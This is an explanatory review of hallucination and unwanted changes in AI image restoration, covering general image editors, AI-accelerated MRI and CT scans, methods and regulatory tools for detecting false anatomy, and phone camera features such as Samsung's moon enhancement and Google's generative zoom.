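| Instruction | PSNR | Degradation removed | Content preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the degraded input) | 25.27 | – | – |
| Short request | 23.94 | 67.9 | 47.8 |
| Detailed request | 24.75 | 71.4 | 50.9 |
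| Written for each picture | 25.49 | 72.5 | 54.2 |
| Written for each picture, with help from text, face, depth and object detectors | 26.01 | 73.0 | 58.5 |

With the short request, the output differed more from the original, pixel by pixel, than the damaged picture did. By LPIPS, a measure of perceptual difference, the output was closer to the original (0.309, against 0.436 for the damaged picture), so the editor did recover something. A user who needs accurate brightness and positions might still be better off with the damaged picture.

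More specific instructions improved both scores. In Sun and colleagues' experiment, fidelity instructions seemed to reduce visual quality somewhat, at least by the no-reference metrics. Telling the editor which parts of a particular picture are damage and which are scenery apparently avoids this loss. But the gains are modest. Expanding the instruction from a sentence to a paragraph raised content preservation by about 3 points, and even the best single-pass instruction left it below 60.

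Conventional restorers scored between 75 and 93 for content preservation on the same pictures, but no more than 29 for removing degradation. They preserved the content largely because they changed the pictures very little. This may also explain the low hallucination rates for conventional models in Liu and colleagues' test, since a model that returns its input almost unchanged has few chances to hallucinate.

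GPT-Image-2.5 was less faithful than Nano Banana 2. With the short request, its average PSNR was 20.87 and its content preservation score was 27.5. Of the twelve methods compared on another 200 pictures, which had no originals, it had the highest MUSIQ score and the lowest content preservation score. Kong and colleagues also show outputs that score better than the clean originals on no-reference metrics even though the editor repainted the text and much of the scene.

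### What "improve" asks for

A request to improve a picture can mean recovering what a better camera would have recorded, or making the picture more attractive, as a portrait studio might by brightening the colours and retouching the skin. An editor that does the second when the user wanted the first has followed an ambiguous instruction in the wrong sense.

All twelve of Sun and colleagues' prompts include a request for better faces, and eight mention skin. If a face in a surveillance picture is ten pixels wide, the input contains no skin texture, so the editor has to invent any that it adds. Prompt LF1 includes requests for both better skin texture and an unchanged identity, but no restorer can be sure of achieving both if the portrait is blurred enough. Invented pores in that output would be a failure of fidelity even though they followed from the request for better skin texture.

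The wording of the prompts similarly excuses some of the failures that Sun and colleagues describe. In one example without a fidelity instruction, the editor turned a grey picture into a colour one. Every prompt without one mentions colours, and several can fairly be read as asking the editor to colourise a black-and-white photograph. The wording does not excuse the artificial flames in another example.

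In one of Kong and colleagues' pictures, a snowy scene at night, both editors removed the snow on the ground as well as the falling snow. A request to remove snow could reasonably cover both. But the editors also turned night into day, and GPT-Image-2.5 made the trees look as if they had sprouted leaves. Kong and colleagues' longer instructions address the ambiguity by telling the editor, for example, to remove falling snow but leave the snow cover. Scores improved with these instructions, which is good evidence that ambiguity causes some of the unwanted changes.

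Ambiguous prompts can't explain all of the unwanted changes. Zuo and colleagues told Nano Banana Pro to remove rain streaks and raindrops while keeping every other element, the colours, the lighting and the atmosphere unchanged. The model still altered backgrounds, and it removed mist along with the rain. Removing the mist is arguable, since people associate mist with rain, but the instruction clearly ruled out changing the backgrounds.

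### When the information is missing

A second explanation is missing information. If it is right, unwanted changes should increase as the damage gets worse, as several of these studies found. Sun and colleagues saw severe changes mostly in small faces, dense crowds and heavily degraded pictures. Nano Banana Pro restored logos and digits correctly when their shapes were still visible, but not characters that the blur had obscured. It also kept colours and fine detail better in light rain than in heavy rain.

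Vijendran, Chen and Shum (2026), in *MDTD-ArtIR*, varied the amount of missing information deliberately. They laid semi-transparent textures, such as cracks and stains, over clean pictures of art using the formula

damaged pixel = α × white + (1 − α) × clean pixel

where α is the opacity at that point, from 0 to 1. Suppose that two neighbouring pixels have brightness 100 and 150 on a scale from 0 to 255. At an opacity of 0.2 they become 131 and 171, which still differ by 40. At 0.9 they become about 240 and 245, and a difference of 5 is easy to lose. The editor also doesn't know α, so a pixel of 240 could be dark paint under a thick stain or pale paint under a thin one.

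Three general editors (GPT Image 1.5, Nano Banana Pro and Flux 2) restored these pictures better than specialist restoration models did, probably in part because the specialist models had been trained on other kinds of damage. The general editors did well at low opacity, but at high opacity, or when a texture resembled part of the artwork, they changed faces and scenes and sometimes continued the damage pattern as if it were part of the picture. They could also change colours and the shape of the frame. Prompts that described the damage and stressed preserving detail and structure helped, especially with Nano Banana Pro.

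No wording can supply a missing letter unless the user already knows it. *Fixing the Last Mile* (2026), which measures this directly, describes a tool that repairs faulty regions of a restored picture using a written instruction and, where needed, a reference picture. When the researchers removed the reference but kept the instruction, the error rose by 68 per cent for text and identity, 10 per cent for the structure of objects, 3.6 per cent for patterns and textures, and 1.6 per cent for subjective feeling. With only 30 regions of each kind, the exact percentages are uncertain, but the order makes sense, because an instruction is enough to make a picture look warmer, while restoring a particular person's face requires knowing what the person looks like.

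*Persistent Identity Preservation in Generative Image Models* (2026) found the same trend in a test on faces, and also a limit to it. The researchers blurred, shrank or darkened clean portraits by increasing amounts. As the damage increased, the general models' restorations lost the person's likeness faster than those from the researchers' own system, which is designed to preserve identity. But the general models drifted noticeably from the person's identity even when the damage was mild, and missing information is a poor explanation for that.

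### When the picture was already good

Pictures that need little or no repair help isolate the remaining causes of invented detail. In *Mitigating Content Shift and Hallucination in GenAI Image Editing via Structural Refinement*, Zhao and Brown (2026) studied requests to adjust tone or brighten dark scenes. For a tone adjustment, the photograph already contains the faces, text and background, and the editor only has to change the colours and contrast. Zhao and Brown found that editors such as Nano Banana still distorted faces and text, moved parts of the picture, and added clouds to skies and people to backgrounds. They deliberately selected 285 affected scenes for their main test, so their results don't show how common these errors are.

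*Localize, Don't Beautify* (Ilyosbekov, 2026) provides the clearest measurements, although it tested requests for previews of cosmetic surgery rather than for a better picture. The November 2026 version covers five current configurations: two of GPT Image 2.6 and one each of Nano Banana 2.1, Seedream 5.0 Pro and FLUX 3. The requested surgery was either a facelift around the jaw and neck or a new nose. The prompts prohibited beauty filters, skin smoothing, wrinkle removal and any change of identity, and required skin tone and lighting to stay identical. The inputs were sharp, synthetic faces.

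To see where the changes fell, Ilyosbekov measured the average colour difference in two areas: the target T, such as the jaw and neck, and a protected area P, which was the upper face. The score is

localisation = T / (T + P)

A score of 1 means that all the measured change was in the target. A score of 0.5 means that both areas changed equally.

With the prompt alone, the median score across all editors was 0.68. For the facelift, four of the five configurations had medians between 0.54 and 0.62, so the forehead and eyes changed roughly 60 to 85 per cent as much as the jaw and neck. The outputs had smoother foreheads and fewer wrinkles around the eyes, despite the explicit prohibition. Pasting only the requested region back onto the original photograph raised the median score to 0.99 because it discarded the unwanted changes the editor had made elsewhere.

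The study is small, with 15 main test faces based on eight synthetic identities and one output for each combination of face, editor and request. GPT Image 2.6 also prepared the test faces, which could affect its own results. Ilyosbekov did not run the same requests without the prohibitions, so the study shows that the prohibitions were insufficient but not how much they helped.

The third explanation is training that favors attractive images, which could account for a smoothed forehead in a sharp picture when the prompt forbids smoothing. Neither a vague instruction nor a lack of information explains that change. A developer might train an editor on people's preferences, and raters like Sun and colleagues' participants, who seldom marked down an altered background, would reward it for attractive changes. Training on photographs that people chose to publish could have a similar effect without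 any ratings, since those photographs may show more blue skies and smooth skin than people see in ordinary life. Outside researchers can't inspect how the commercial models were trained, so they have to infer the training's influence from the outputs.

Some of the changes may also be simple copying errors, since an editor usually redraws the whole picture, including the parts that should stay the same. Such errors could explain displaced edges and some of the lost skin texture, but not why the changes so often flatter the subject. The most common unwanted changes that Ilyosbekov observed were smoother skin, brighter teeth and slightly larger eyes, and random errors should make eyes smaller about as often as larger.

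FLUX 3 behaved differently from the other editors. For the facelift, its localisation score was perfect only because it mostly returned the picture unchanged. For the nose, it made an edit about as strong as the others' but left the upper face nearly untouched, with a median score of 0.99. This measure would not detect changes to the cheeks or hair, but the result suggests that a general editor can alter one part of a face on a written instruction without also retouching the forehead.

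## Medical imaging studies: false and missing anatomy in enhanced scans

Hospitals use restoration software mainly to collect less data from each patient. An MRI scanner records an image as a set of patterns, from broad shapes to fine edges, and measures them one line at a time. Measuring every line takes long enough to make patients uncomfortable, and movement blurs the image, as Heckel, Jacob and colleagues (2024) explain in *Deep learning for accelerated and robust MRI reconstruction*. A scan accelerated fourfold skips three quarters of the lines. In CT, fewer or weaker X-ray exposures mean less radiation. In PET, which maps a radioactive tracer inside the body, doctors can inject less of the tracer.

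The skipped lines belong to the null space described earlier, so the data can't determine what they contained. If software sets them to zero, the anatomy blurs and faint ghost copies appear elsewhere in the picture. A network trained on complete scans instead fills them in with whatever usually accompanies the measured part. Many systems also force the output to match the lines the scanner measured, which guards against intrinsic hallucinations but not extrinsic ones.

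All the major makers of MRI scanners now offer this kind of reconstruction, according to Ursprung, Agrotis and colleagues (2025) in *Prostate MRI Using Deep Learning Reconstruction in Response to Cancer Screening Demands*. Haller (2025), in *The current status of AI accelerated MRI techniques in clinical use*, says the benefits include shorter waiting lists, more comfortable patients and fewer motion artifacts, but warns that lesions can appear or disappear at very high acceleration. Webber and Reader (2024) argue in *Diffusion models for medical image reconstruction* that, for low-dose PET and CT with few exposures, diffusion models may suit hospitals better than earlier networks if researchers can settle the concerns about hallucination.

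When the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the first AI product for MRI super-resolution, the physician Luke Oakden-Rayner wrote that many people worried about the safety of such systems. Iagaru and colleagues note that hallucinations appeared even in some of the highest-ranked entries in the 2020 fastMRI challenge, a contest to reconstruct brain scans from reduced data. The contest did not determine whether these errors would change a diagnosis.

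### Cancer detection in faster prostate scans

One way to test restored scans is to run a cancer detector on them, as van Lohuizen, Roest and colleagues (2024) did in *Assessing deep learning reconstruction for faster prostate MRI*. They collected the scans of 1,535 patients from three Dutch hospitals and discarded three quarters or seven eighths of the data from each scan. They trained one network to restore the scans, with SSIM as its target, and another to mark likely cancers on complete scans. A lesion counted as a likely cancer if experienced radiologists had rated it as suspicious, whether or not a biopsy later confirmed it.

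The researchers then tested both networks on 306 other patients. They measured detection by the area under a curve that plots the share of cancers found against the number of false alarms per patient, from 0.1 to 2.5.

| Scan | SSIM | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 1 (by definition) | 1.58 |
| A quarter of the data, plain reconstruction | 0.68 | 1.29 |
| A quarter of the data, restored by the network | 0.78 | 1.33 |
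| An eighth of the data, plain reconstruction | 0.51 | 0.95 |
| An eighth of the data, restored by the network | 0.67 | 1.12 |

If the researchers measured the area on a linear scale, a score of 1.58 corresponds to finding about 66 per cent of the cancers on average, and 1.33 to about 55 per cent.

Van Lohuizen and colleagues conclude that AI reconstruction makes attractive images but may reduce diagnostic accuracy. This is true compared with a complete scan. Compared with using the same reduced data without the network, both scores rose, although the gains in detection were small enough to be chance. The researchers reduced accuracy by discarding data, and the network did not restore it.

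SSIM overstated how much the network had restored. With a quarter of the data, the network recovered 31 per cent of the lost SSIM but only 14 per cent of the lost detection score. With an eighth, the figures were closer, at 33 and 27 per cent.

Much of the damage was false alarms. At one setting, the detector flagged 84 per cent of the patients with likely cancer on both the complete and the fourfold-accelerated scans. But the share of other patients it wrongly flagged rose from 25 per cent on the complete scans to 46 per cent on the accelerated ones.

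It is hard to say how many of these mistakes came from false anatomy. In one example, the restored scan had a subtle break in brightness at the edge of the gland, and the detector marked a lesion there that it had not marked on the complete scan. In another, the detector missed a lesion on the restored scan that it had found on the complete one. But a detector trained only on complete scans might also make mistakes on unfamiliar texture that would not mislead a person. The researchers chose not to retrain it on restored scans, arguing that radiologists don't retrain for each new technique either, and that a retrained detector might learn to overlook hallucinations. This choice is reasonable, but it makes the two causes hard to separate.

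The researchers picked the 15 test cases in which the detector's output changed most and the 15 in which it changed least. A radiologist with more than eight years' experience then judged whether each restored scan was consistent with the complete one. Cohen's kappa for agreement between the radiologist and the detector was 0.2 at fourfold acceleration and 0.4 at eightfold. The 95 per cent interval for the fourfold figure runs from about −0.1 to 0.5, so that agreement could be due to chance. Agreement should have been easier than usual, since these were the most extreme cases in the test set. The detector's errors at fourfold acceleration are therefore weak evidence of errors that a radiologist would make.

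The study also simulated the acceleration from finished images. Real scanners record with several receiving coils at once, each with a slightly different view of the body, and software can use those differences to estimate some of the data in the skipped lines. Fourfold acceleration may therefore lose more information in this study than it would in a hospital.

### What radiologists found

Studies with human readers are more favourable. Ursprung and colleagues reviewed 33 studies of AI reconstruction for prostate MRI, published up to March 2025. In those that accelerated the main anatomical series, scans were 1.56 to 7.7 times faster than standard ones, and no study reported worse objective image quality. Readers preferred the AI images at low acceleration and rated them about equal to standard images at threefold acceleration and above.

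Fewer studies tested diagnosis. In one, readers did about as well as usual on lesions in the inner part of the gland at threefold acceleration. Thirteen studies compared the suspicion scores that radiologists gave to AI and standard images, and most found good agreement or no significant difference. Results were mixed for detecting cancer that had grown beyond the prostate, with similar performance in one study and worse in another. According to the review, AI detectors trained on conventional scans also did worse on AI-reconstructed ones, which supports the suspicion that van Lohuizen and colleagues' detector was partly reacting to an unfamiliar style of picture.

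The largest reduction in scan time in the review comes from a study of 77 men, in which an examination of 3 minutes 28 seconds gave diagnostic performance comparable to one of 25 minutes 45 seconds. The short examination also left out the series with injected contrast dye, so the network accounts for only part of the time saved.

These studies are better at ruling out frequent errors than rare ones. The median test group for the anatomical series had 46 participants. If a reconstruction method hid or invented an important lesion in one patient in 50, a group of that size would have about a 40 per cent chance of containing no such case. Finding no significant difference between two kinds of scan in a small group also does not show that they are equivalent. Ursprung and colleagues could not pool the diagnostic results because only one study reported them in enough detail. They did pool the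 ratings of image quality, which favoured AI but not significantly, and they found signs that unfavourable results had gone unpublished.

Confidence ratings don't show that a scan is accurate either, since a radiologist would presumably also feel confident when looking at a convincing false lesion. *Optimizing Image Quality with High-Resolution, Deep-Learning-Based Diffusion-Weighted Imaging in Breast Cancer Patients* compared AI and standard scans of 38 patients. The AI scans took 22 per cent less time, and readers found them sharper and felt more confident in their diagnoses. One reader noticed slightly more artifacts in the AI scans, but this didn't affect confidence.

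There is fair evidence that people can read prostate scans accelerated about threefold as well as standard ones. At higher acceleration factors, the evidence is mostly about how the images look.

### New artifacts in brain scans

The highest figure in this literature comes from a study by Hakim and co-authors in the *American Journal of Neuroradiology*. They compared standard brain scans with accelerated scans made using Deep Resolve Boost, a reconstruction program sold by Siemens Healthineers. Iagaru and colleagues cite the results as evidence that hallucinations in MRI are not rare.

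Image quality was rated good or fair in 94.5 per cent of cases, and at least as good as in the standard scan in 95.7 per cent of sequences. (A sequence is one series of images, and a brain examination usually includes several.) But the outlines of some important regions, including the hippocampus and the brainstem, were less clear. Existing artifacts were more pronounced in 27.3 per cent of the accelerated sequences, and new ones appeared in 84.8 per cent.

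As quoted, the 84.8 per cent figure is a share of sequences, not of patients with false findings. An artifact is any flaw that comes from the imaging process, whether or not it resembles anatomy. Zeller, of Siemens Healthineers, explains in *Helpful Hints for Using Deep Learning Image Reconstruction* that the program has to remove noise while staying consistent with the raw data, and so tends to smooth regions that would otherwise be very noisy. *Research strategy for improving aliasing artifacts caused by DRB (Deep Resolve Boost)* (Song and Kim, 2025) deals with ghost copies in scans of the lower spine, a familiar fault of accelerated MRI. Smoothing or ghosting could count as a new artifact without being a hallucination in any of the senses discussed earlier.

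Hakim and co-authors show two patients whose accelerated scans had less noise and slightly better overall quality than the standard ones, but also had new artifacts in the temporal lobes that a doctor could mistake for abnormal tissue. Other sequences from the same examinations, including high-resolution 3D images, showed no lesions there. Radiologists routinely cross-check sequences this way, which is one reason a false mark in one sequence need not lead to a false diagnosis. The check would be less reliable if the same network had reconstructed every sequence.

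The two sets of figures are compatible because they measure different things. An overall quality rating depends mostly on noise and sharpness across the whole image, and a mark a few millimetres wide hardly affects either.

### Planting false anatomy on purpose

Because experts disagree about where the hallucinations are, studies of real scans have no reliable answer key. Kim and colleagues made one by planting the errors themselves. Their program, HalluGen, modifies the way a diffusion model restores a scan:

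1. After each step of noise removal, an ordinary restoration nudges the picture so that a degraded copy of it would be closer to the input.
2. To plant an intrinsic error, HalluGen reverses the nudge inside a small patch, which drives that patch away from the input.
3. To plant an extrinsic error, it keeps the nudge everywhere but also pushes the patch away from the original, both in its pixels and in the features that a vision network computes from it.
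4. It measures the change and starts again if the patch doesn't meet the definition.

Throughout the process, the diffusion model keeps adjusting the image towards realistic anatomy. The resulting image shows a brain with a misshapen or extra fold and no visible seam around it.

The researchers applied this to 1,450 brain images, after degrading them to resemble the output of cheap scanners with weak magnets. Each image has three restored versions, for a total of 4,350: one with no planted errors, one with intrinsic errors and one with extrinsic errors. Inside the altered patches, the overlap between the tissue outlines and the true ones fell from 0.86 to about 0.36, where 1 is a perfect match.

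Two experts tried to tell AI-restored scans with planted errors from ordinary AI restorations and were right 50.5 per cent of the time, about the rate expected from guessing. This shows that they couldn't reliably spot the planted errors in restored scans, but the test didn't compare restored scans with real ones.

Kim and colleagues used the answer key to test automatic scores. The table gives the chance that a score rates a randomly chosen picture with errors as worse than a randomly chosen picture without them, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The last column covers 300 outputs of real upscalers, which the researchers labelled by hand.

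| Score | Planted intrinsic errors | Planted extrinsic errors | Real errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| PSNR | 0.59 | 0.51 | 0.58 |
| MS-SSIM (SSIM at several scales) | 0.79 | 0.21 | 0.57 |
| LPIPS | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| VIF | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| SHAFE with ResNet50 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.58 |
| SHAFE with MedSAM | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| SHAFE with DINOv3 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.79 |

VIF, the best existing measure in Rocafort and colleagues' study of photographs, was no better than guessing on extrinsic errors. MS-SSIM was worse than guessing and gave the altered picture the better score about four times in five. These scores average over the whole image, so a false structure in one corner has little effect on them.

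SHAFE is the researchers' own remedy for this. It blurs both images slightly, divides them into patches and uses a vision network to compute a distance d between each restored patch and the original one. It then takes a weighted average in which the worst patches count most:

weight of a patch = exp(d/τ) / sum of exp(d/τ) over all patches

A smaller τ puts more of the weight on the patches with the largest distances. Suppose an image has 100 patches, 99 with a harmless distance of 0.05 and one with a false structure at 0.8. The ordinary average is 0.058, barely above the 0.05 of an image with no false structure. With τ set to 0.1, the bad patch gets 95 per cent of the weight and the score is 0.76.

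Results depended heavily on the vision network. The version with DINOv3 did well on both planted and real errors. The version with ResNet50, which was trained on ordinary photographs, was among the best on planted errors but no better than PSNR on real ones, so success on planted errors does not reliably carry over to practice.

Kim and colleagues also trained a small network to detect errors using only the degraded input and the output, as a hospital would need to do if it had no complete scan for comparison. On the same scale, the network scored 0.91 for planted intrinsic errors, 0.77 for planted extrinsic errors and 0.73 for real errors. Extrinsic errors fit the input, so the network must have detected them using learned patterns of normal brain anatomy or faint traces of the planting process. Its score on real errors, which have no such traces, suggests that it did not rely on traces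 alone.

HalluGen lets users control the location, size and severity of an error but not what it depicts, so they cannot request a tumour, for example. It also has difficulty producing convincing errors in smooth regions. The medical collection covers only brain MRI.

### Checking a scan patch by patch

Four scientists at the FDA have developed a test that outlines suspect areas directly. Kc, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *sFRC for assessing hallucinations in medical image restoration*, compare each restored scan with a reference made from complete data by standard methods. The name stands for scanning Fourier ring correlation, and the test works as follows:

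1. Cut both images into matching patches, 64 pixels wide for the main CT test and 48 for MRI.
2. Split each patch into patterns of increasing fineness, from broad shapes to sharp edges. Each level of fineness forms a ring in the patch's Fourier transform.
3. At each level, compute how well the two patches agree.
4. Find the level at which agreement first drops to a set value, 0.5 for CT and 0.75 for MRI.
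5. Flag the patch if the drop comes too early, at a coarser level than a threshold fixed in advance.

The agreement in step 3 is a correlation:

FRC(ring) = sum of F₁ × F₂* / √(sum of |F₁|² × sum of |F₂|²)

F₁ and F₂ are the Fourier transforms of the two patches, the asterisk marks the complex conjugate, and each sum runs over one ring. Identical patches score 1 on every ring.

The researchers marked patches that clearly contained false anatomy and noted the spatial frequency at which each stopped agreeing with the reference. They set the threshold just above the highest of these frequencies, so that the test catches all the known examples. In the CT experiment this gave 0.35 cycles per millimetre, which they relaxed to 0.33. A patch therefore passes if it agrees with the reference on patterns that repeat every 3 millimetres or more. The researchers had shrunk the scans by a factor of four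 in each direction, which preserves patterns down to about 3.8 millimetres, so the test requires the network to be right about detail slightly finer than its input recorded.

The researchers trained a GAN on six patients' scans and tested it on 188 images from another patient. The GAN turned a single loop of bowel into two in one place and gave fatty tissue the brightness of air in another. The second error is serious because radiologists look for even small amounts of air where there should be none. The table shows how many patches the test flagged in these and other experiments. "Sharp" scans were processed with a different filter from the one used in the GAN's training.

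| Scan | Method | PSNR | Patches flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| CT, smooth | Bicubic enlargement | 33.9 | 36.8% |
| CT, smooth | GAN | 36.7 | 3.7% |
| CT, smooth | Newer GAN | 39.9 | 4.2% |
| CT, sharp | Bicubic enlargement | 32.9 | 39.0% |
| CT, sharp | GAN | 33.7 | 6.5% |
| CT, sharp | Newer GAN | 36.1 | 7.5% |
| MRI, complete | Plain reconstruction | 30.5 | 1.0% |
| MRI, half the data | Plain reconstruction | 29.2 | 11.2% |
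| MRI, a third of the data | Plain reconstruction | 27.7 | 30.6% |
| MRI, a third of the data | Neural network | 28.2 | 21.9% |
| MRI, a third of the data | Total variation (no training images) | 28.1 | 21.4% |

Kc and colleagues call these percentages hallucination rates, but their test counts lost detail as well as false detail, as Ryou and colleagues' measure does for photographs. This is why it flags more than a third of the patches from bicubic enlargement, which adds no anatomy. By this standard, both GANs were far more faithful than plain enlargement, and the MRI network was somewhat more faithful than plain reconstruction from the same data. All the methods that worked from a third of the data had rates well above the 1 per cent for a complete scan.

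The first GAN produced 75 per cent more flagged patches on sharp scans, which were unlike its training images, than on smooth ones. The figure for bicubic enlargement hardly changed, so unfamiliar data seems to have caused most of the GAN's increase.

Kc and colleagues also argue that PSNR is inconsistent with their findings, which the table only partly supports. The newer GAN had a better PSNR than the first but also more flagged patches. For MRI, though, PSNR ranks the five methods in the same order as the patch test, apart from a near tie between the last two. *Hallucination Index* (Tivnan, Yoon and colleagues, 2024) proposes a metric of the same name that compares the overall distributions of restored and reference images. It did worse, giving the network's output from a third of the data a better score than the complete scan.

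The evidence for the test is still limited. The CT images used to set the threshold came from the same patient as the test images. The MRI results cover only 196 patches from four images, taken from the study of children's scans in *On hallucinations in tomographic image reconstruction*. A medical officer who reviewed the flagged MRI patches found some anomaly in nearly all of them, but the researchers give no overall count of the false structures that the test missed. Their examples of missed structures include a fold of the brain that the null-space maps also missed. When the CT test missed a false structure in one slice, it often detected it in a neighbouring one, so the test works better on a stack of images than on a single slice.

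The number of flagged patches also depends on how strict the user makes the test. Kc and colleagues tried it on a CT image reconstructed from only 36 X-ray views, which reduces the radiation dose. The reconstruction method combined a network with the physics of the scanner. At a threshold of 0.33, the test flagged nothing. At 0.50, with smaller patches, it flagged several regions, and a medical officer confirmed faults that included a distorted bowel and a missing boundary between muscles. Two products' rates can therefore be compared only at the same settings. For low-dose scans, where the network's task is to remove noise, the researchers warn that the test may react to the noise itself and need further tuning.

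For CT in general, nobody seems to know how common such errors are. In *Problems in Assessing AI Image Quality*, Kachelrieß, a physicist at the German Cancer Research Center, lists the likelihood of added or removed lesions as unknown and the clinical risk as high, because a false lesion looks just like a real one. The same slides suggest that software design makes a large difference, since hallucinations can easily happen when a network works on the finished image but are very unlikely when it works on the raw X-ray measurements.

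### What makers have to show

In the United States, most makers of scanners and imaging software apply to the FDA through the 510(k) route, which requires them to show that a new product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The usual laboratory tests use phantoms, uniform objects containing simple shapes such as discs, wires and bars. Kc and colleagues point out that engineers designed these tests for linear systems, where performance on a simple shape predicts performance on a complicated one. Neural networks are nonlinear, so one could reproduce every bar in a phantom and still alter a loop of bowel in a patient's scan.

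Tests with human readers come closer to clinical use, but each covers a particular task, such as finding small liver lesions. They may not reveal types of error that nobody thought to look for.

In September 2025 the FDA added the patch test to its *Catalog of Regulatory Science Tools to Help Assess New Medical Devices*, for companies developing CT and MRI products that they may submit through 510(k). Companies can use the test to measure false and missing anatomy, but the entry sets no limit on how much a product may produce. Users choose the threshold, which they should base on clinical criteria or imaging theory. The entry is also more positive than the research behind it. According to the entry, the flagged MRI patches overlapped fully with the regions in the null-space maps, whereas Kc and colleagues describe the overlap as large but incomplete.

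According to the entry, the test's main limitation is that it can't find hallucinations without a reference image. A company can make complete scans of volunteers and compare them with accelerated ones before it sells a product, but a hospital that uses the product to save time or radiation will usually have only the accelerated scan.

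## Tests of phone cameras and consumer photo and video tools

A phone camera also rebuilds pictures from incomplete data, but its maker doesn't have to show a regulator how often the software invents detail. Most of the public evidence comes from makers' web pages, journalists' reviews and a few experiments by phone owners.

### From burst to finished picture

A typical phone makes a photograph in five steps, though makers combine or reorder some of them:

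1. Burst capture: one press of the shutter records several frames in quick succession. Levoy (2014), in *HDR+*, described an early version for Google's Nexus phones, which was meant for dim scenes and for scenes with both very bright and very dark areas.
2. Alignment and merging: the software lines up the frames and combines them into one.
3. Denoising: it removes the random speckle that remains.
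4. Zoom: beyond the reach of the lens, it crops the picture and enlarges the crop.
5. Scene-specific enhancement: it recognises a subject, such as the moon, and applies processing designed for that subject.

The first two steps work with measured light. Noise differs from frame to frame, so averaging 16 frames cuts it to about a quarter. Merging can also recover fine detail, because a hand-held phone shakes and each frame samples the scene from a slightly different position. *Handheld Multi-Frame Super-Resolution* describes the method behind Google's Super Res Zoom. Each point on an ordinary sensor records only red, green or blue, and software normally estimates the other two colours from neighbouring points. Super Res Zoom fills in all three colours from the shifted frames, so less has to be estimated.

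Suppose a row of fine detail has the brightnesses 0, 0, 0, 200, 200, 200, and each sensor pixel averages two neighbouring values. One frame records 0, 100, 200, and the middle reading could come from a sharp edge or from plain grey. If hand movement shifts the image by half a sensor pixel, the next frame averages the second value with the third and the fourth with the fifth, giving 0 and 200. The third value must then be 0 and the fourth 200, so the edge is real. Hand movement can't reveal fine stripes of 200, 0, 200, 0, because any two neighbours average 100 and the stripes look like flat grey in every frame.

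Merging frames therefore allows only a limited zoom. Google Research's *See Better and Further with Super Res Zoom on the Pixel 3* says merging can match a 2x or 3x optical zoom in good light. *Mobile Computational Photography* (2021) puts the limit at no more than 2x and concludes that a general zoom also needs software that enlarges a single merged frame. If that software is a neural network, it uses a learned prior. Scene-specific enhancement also uses one when a network has learned what the subject looks like. Denoising can be done by simple averaging or by a network that replaces speckle with texture based on its training.

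### The moon test

Samsung has sold phones with a 100x zoom since 2020 and has promoted their pictures of the moon. According to 9to5Google, the magazine Input tested the feature in 2021 and found that AI was crucial to the result but the phone really was capturing the moon. The Reddit user ibreakphotos was not convinced and ran a different test in March 2023.

According to TechSpot, the user downloaded a sharp photograph of the moon, shrank it to 170 by 170 pixels and blurred it until the details were gone. The user then displayed it full-screen on a monitor, switched off the lights, and photographed it from across the room with the phone's zoom. The phone's photo showed craters. Merging more frames could not have produced them, because every frame showed the same blur.

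A follow-up test put two blurred moons side by side on the screen. The phone added detail to one and left the other blurred. This is stronger evidence than the earlier test, because general sharpening would have treated both moons alike. According to AppleMagazine's *Samsung Galaxy’s Space Zoom Moon Shots Found to Be Fake*, the tester concluded that a model trained on pictures of the moon was recognising it and adding texture.

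Samsung said it applies no overlays or texture effects, according to MacRumors' *Samsung 'Fake' Moon Shots Controversy Puts Computational Photography in the Spotlight* (2023). In a longer explanation, Samsung said its Scene Optimiser feature has recognised the moon since the Galaxy S21. According to the company, the phone merges more than 10 frames, then a "detail enhancement engine" based on deep learning removes the remaining noise and enhances details. The phone also darkens the sky around an early-evening moon. Owners can switch Scene Optimiser off.

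Samsung's denial and the Reddit experiment can both be right, because a network can draw craters it has learned without pasting in a stored picture. Samsung's account of the engine is consistent with this. Samsung also says it is working to reduce confusion between the real moon and pictures of it. That would stop the Reddit test from working but might not change how the phone processes photographs of the real moon.

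The moon is an unusually easy subject because it always turns nearly the same face to the Earth, so craters learned from other photographs will often be roughly in the right place. The phone's picture didn't match the blurred disc on the monitor, but it may have resembled the real moon fairly closely. A network can't be relied on to do the same for a stranger's face or a shop sign. In *Samsung’s Moon photos are fake*, Johnson accepted that the pictures were fake but argued that much phone photography is too, and that Samsung had gone only a little further.

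### Generative zoom

Google went further in August 2025 with the Pixel 10 Pro. Its Pro Res Zoom feature, which works beyond 30x and up to 100x, runs a diffusion model on the phone after the owner takes the picture. According to Google's *See Pixel 10 Pro's new zoom tech in action*, the model uses the shapes and colours that are there and then "fills in the rest of the missing information". Google renamed the feature Pro Zoom the following March, according to TechRepublic's *Google Simplifies Pixel 10 Pro’s 100x Zoom Branding With New Name* (2026).

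The phone's telephoto lens magnifies 5x and has a 48-megapixel sensor, according to Google. At 30x the phone uses a sixth of the frame's width and height, or about 1.3 million pixels. At 100x it uses a twentieth of each, or about 120,000 pixels. Enlarging that crop to a 12-megapixel photograph would mean making 100 pixels from each recorded one, whereas the usual laboratory test requires 16. The burst supplies some extra information, but not nearly enough to make up for the missing pixels.

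Johnson's *The newest Pixels put generative AI right inside the camera* quotes Isaac Reynolds, who manages the Pixel camera at Google, as saying that generative AI is "just a different algorithm with different artifacts". Conventional zoom software has always produced artifacts too, but the phone's owner can see that a smeared or blocky patch is a fault. The owner could easily mistake a well-drawn false window for a real one.

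If the phone detects a person, it uses the model only on the rest of the picture and processes the person conventionally. Android Authority's *The Pixel 10 Pro's 100x zoom is Google's most controversial use* (2025) shows why that is wise. A diffusion upscaler, run eight times on the same low-resolution face at the same settings, produced eight slightly different people, with changes to the eyes, eyebrows and hairline. The upscaler was not Google's and the face was itself AI-generated, so the test does not show how often a Pixel would fail. The safeguard also depends on the phone recognising a person in a very poor picture.

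Google recommended the feature for landscapes and landmarks and suggested keeping wildlife shots to about 30x to 60x zoom, according to the same article. The writer attributes this to fur being harder to fake convincingly than stone.

Weeks before the Pixel 10 launch, *Hallucination Score*, a paper partly from Samsung's AI Center in Toronto, warned that current generative upscalers "cannot be trusted to output acceptable details" in settings such as digital zoom on phones. The paper argued that the risk of alienating users was too high, because they would find damaged content worse than simple blur. It based this judgement on research models, not on any phone's software.

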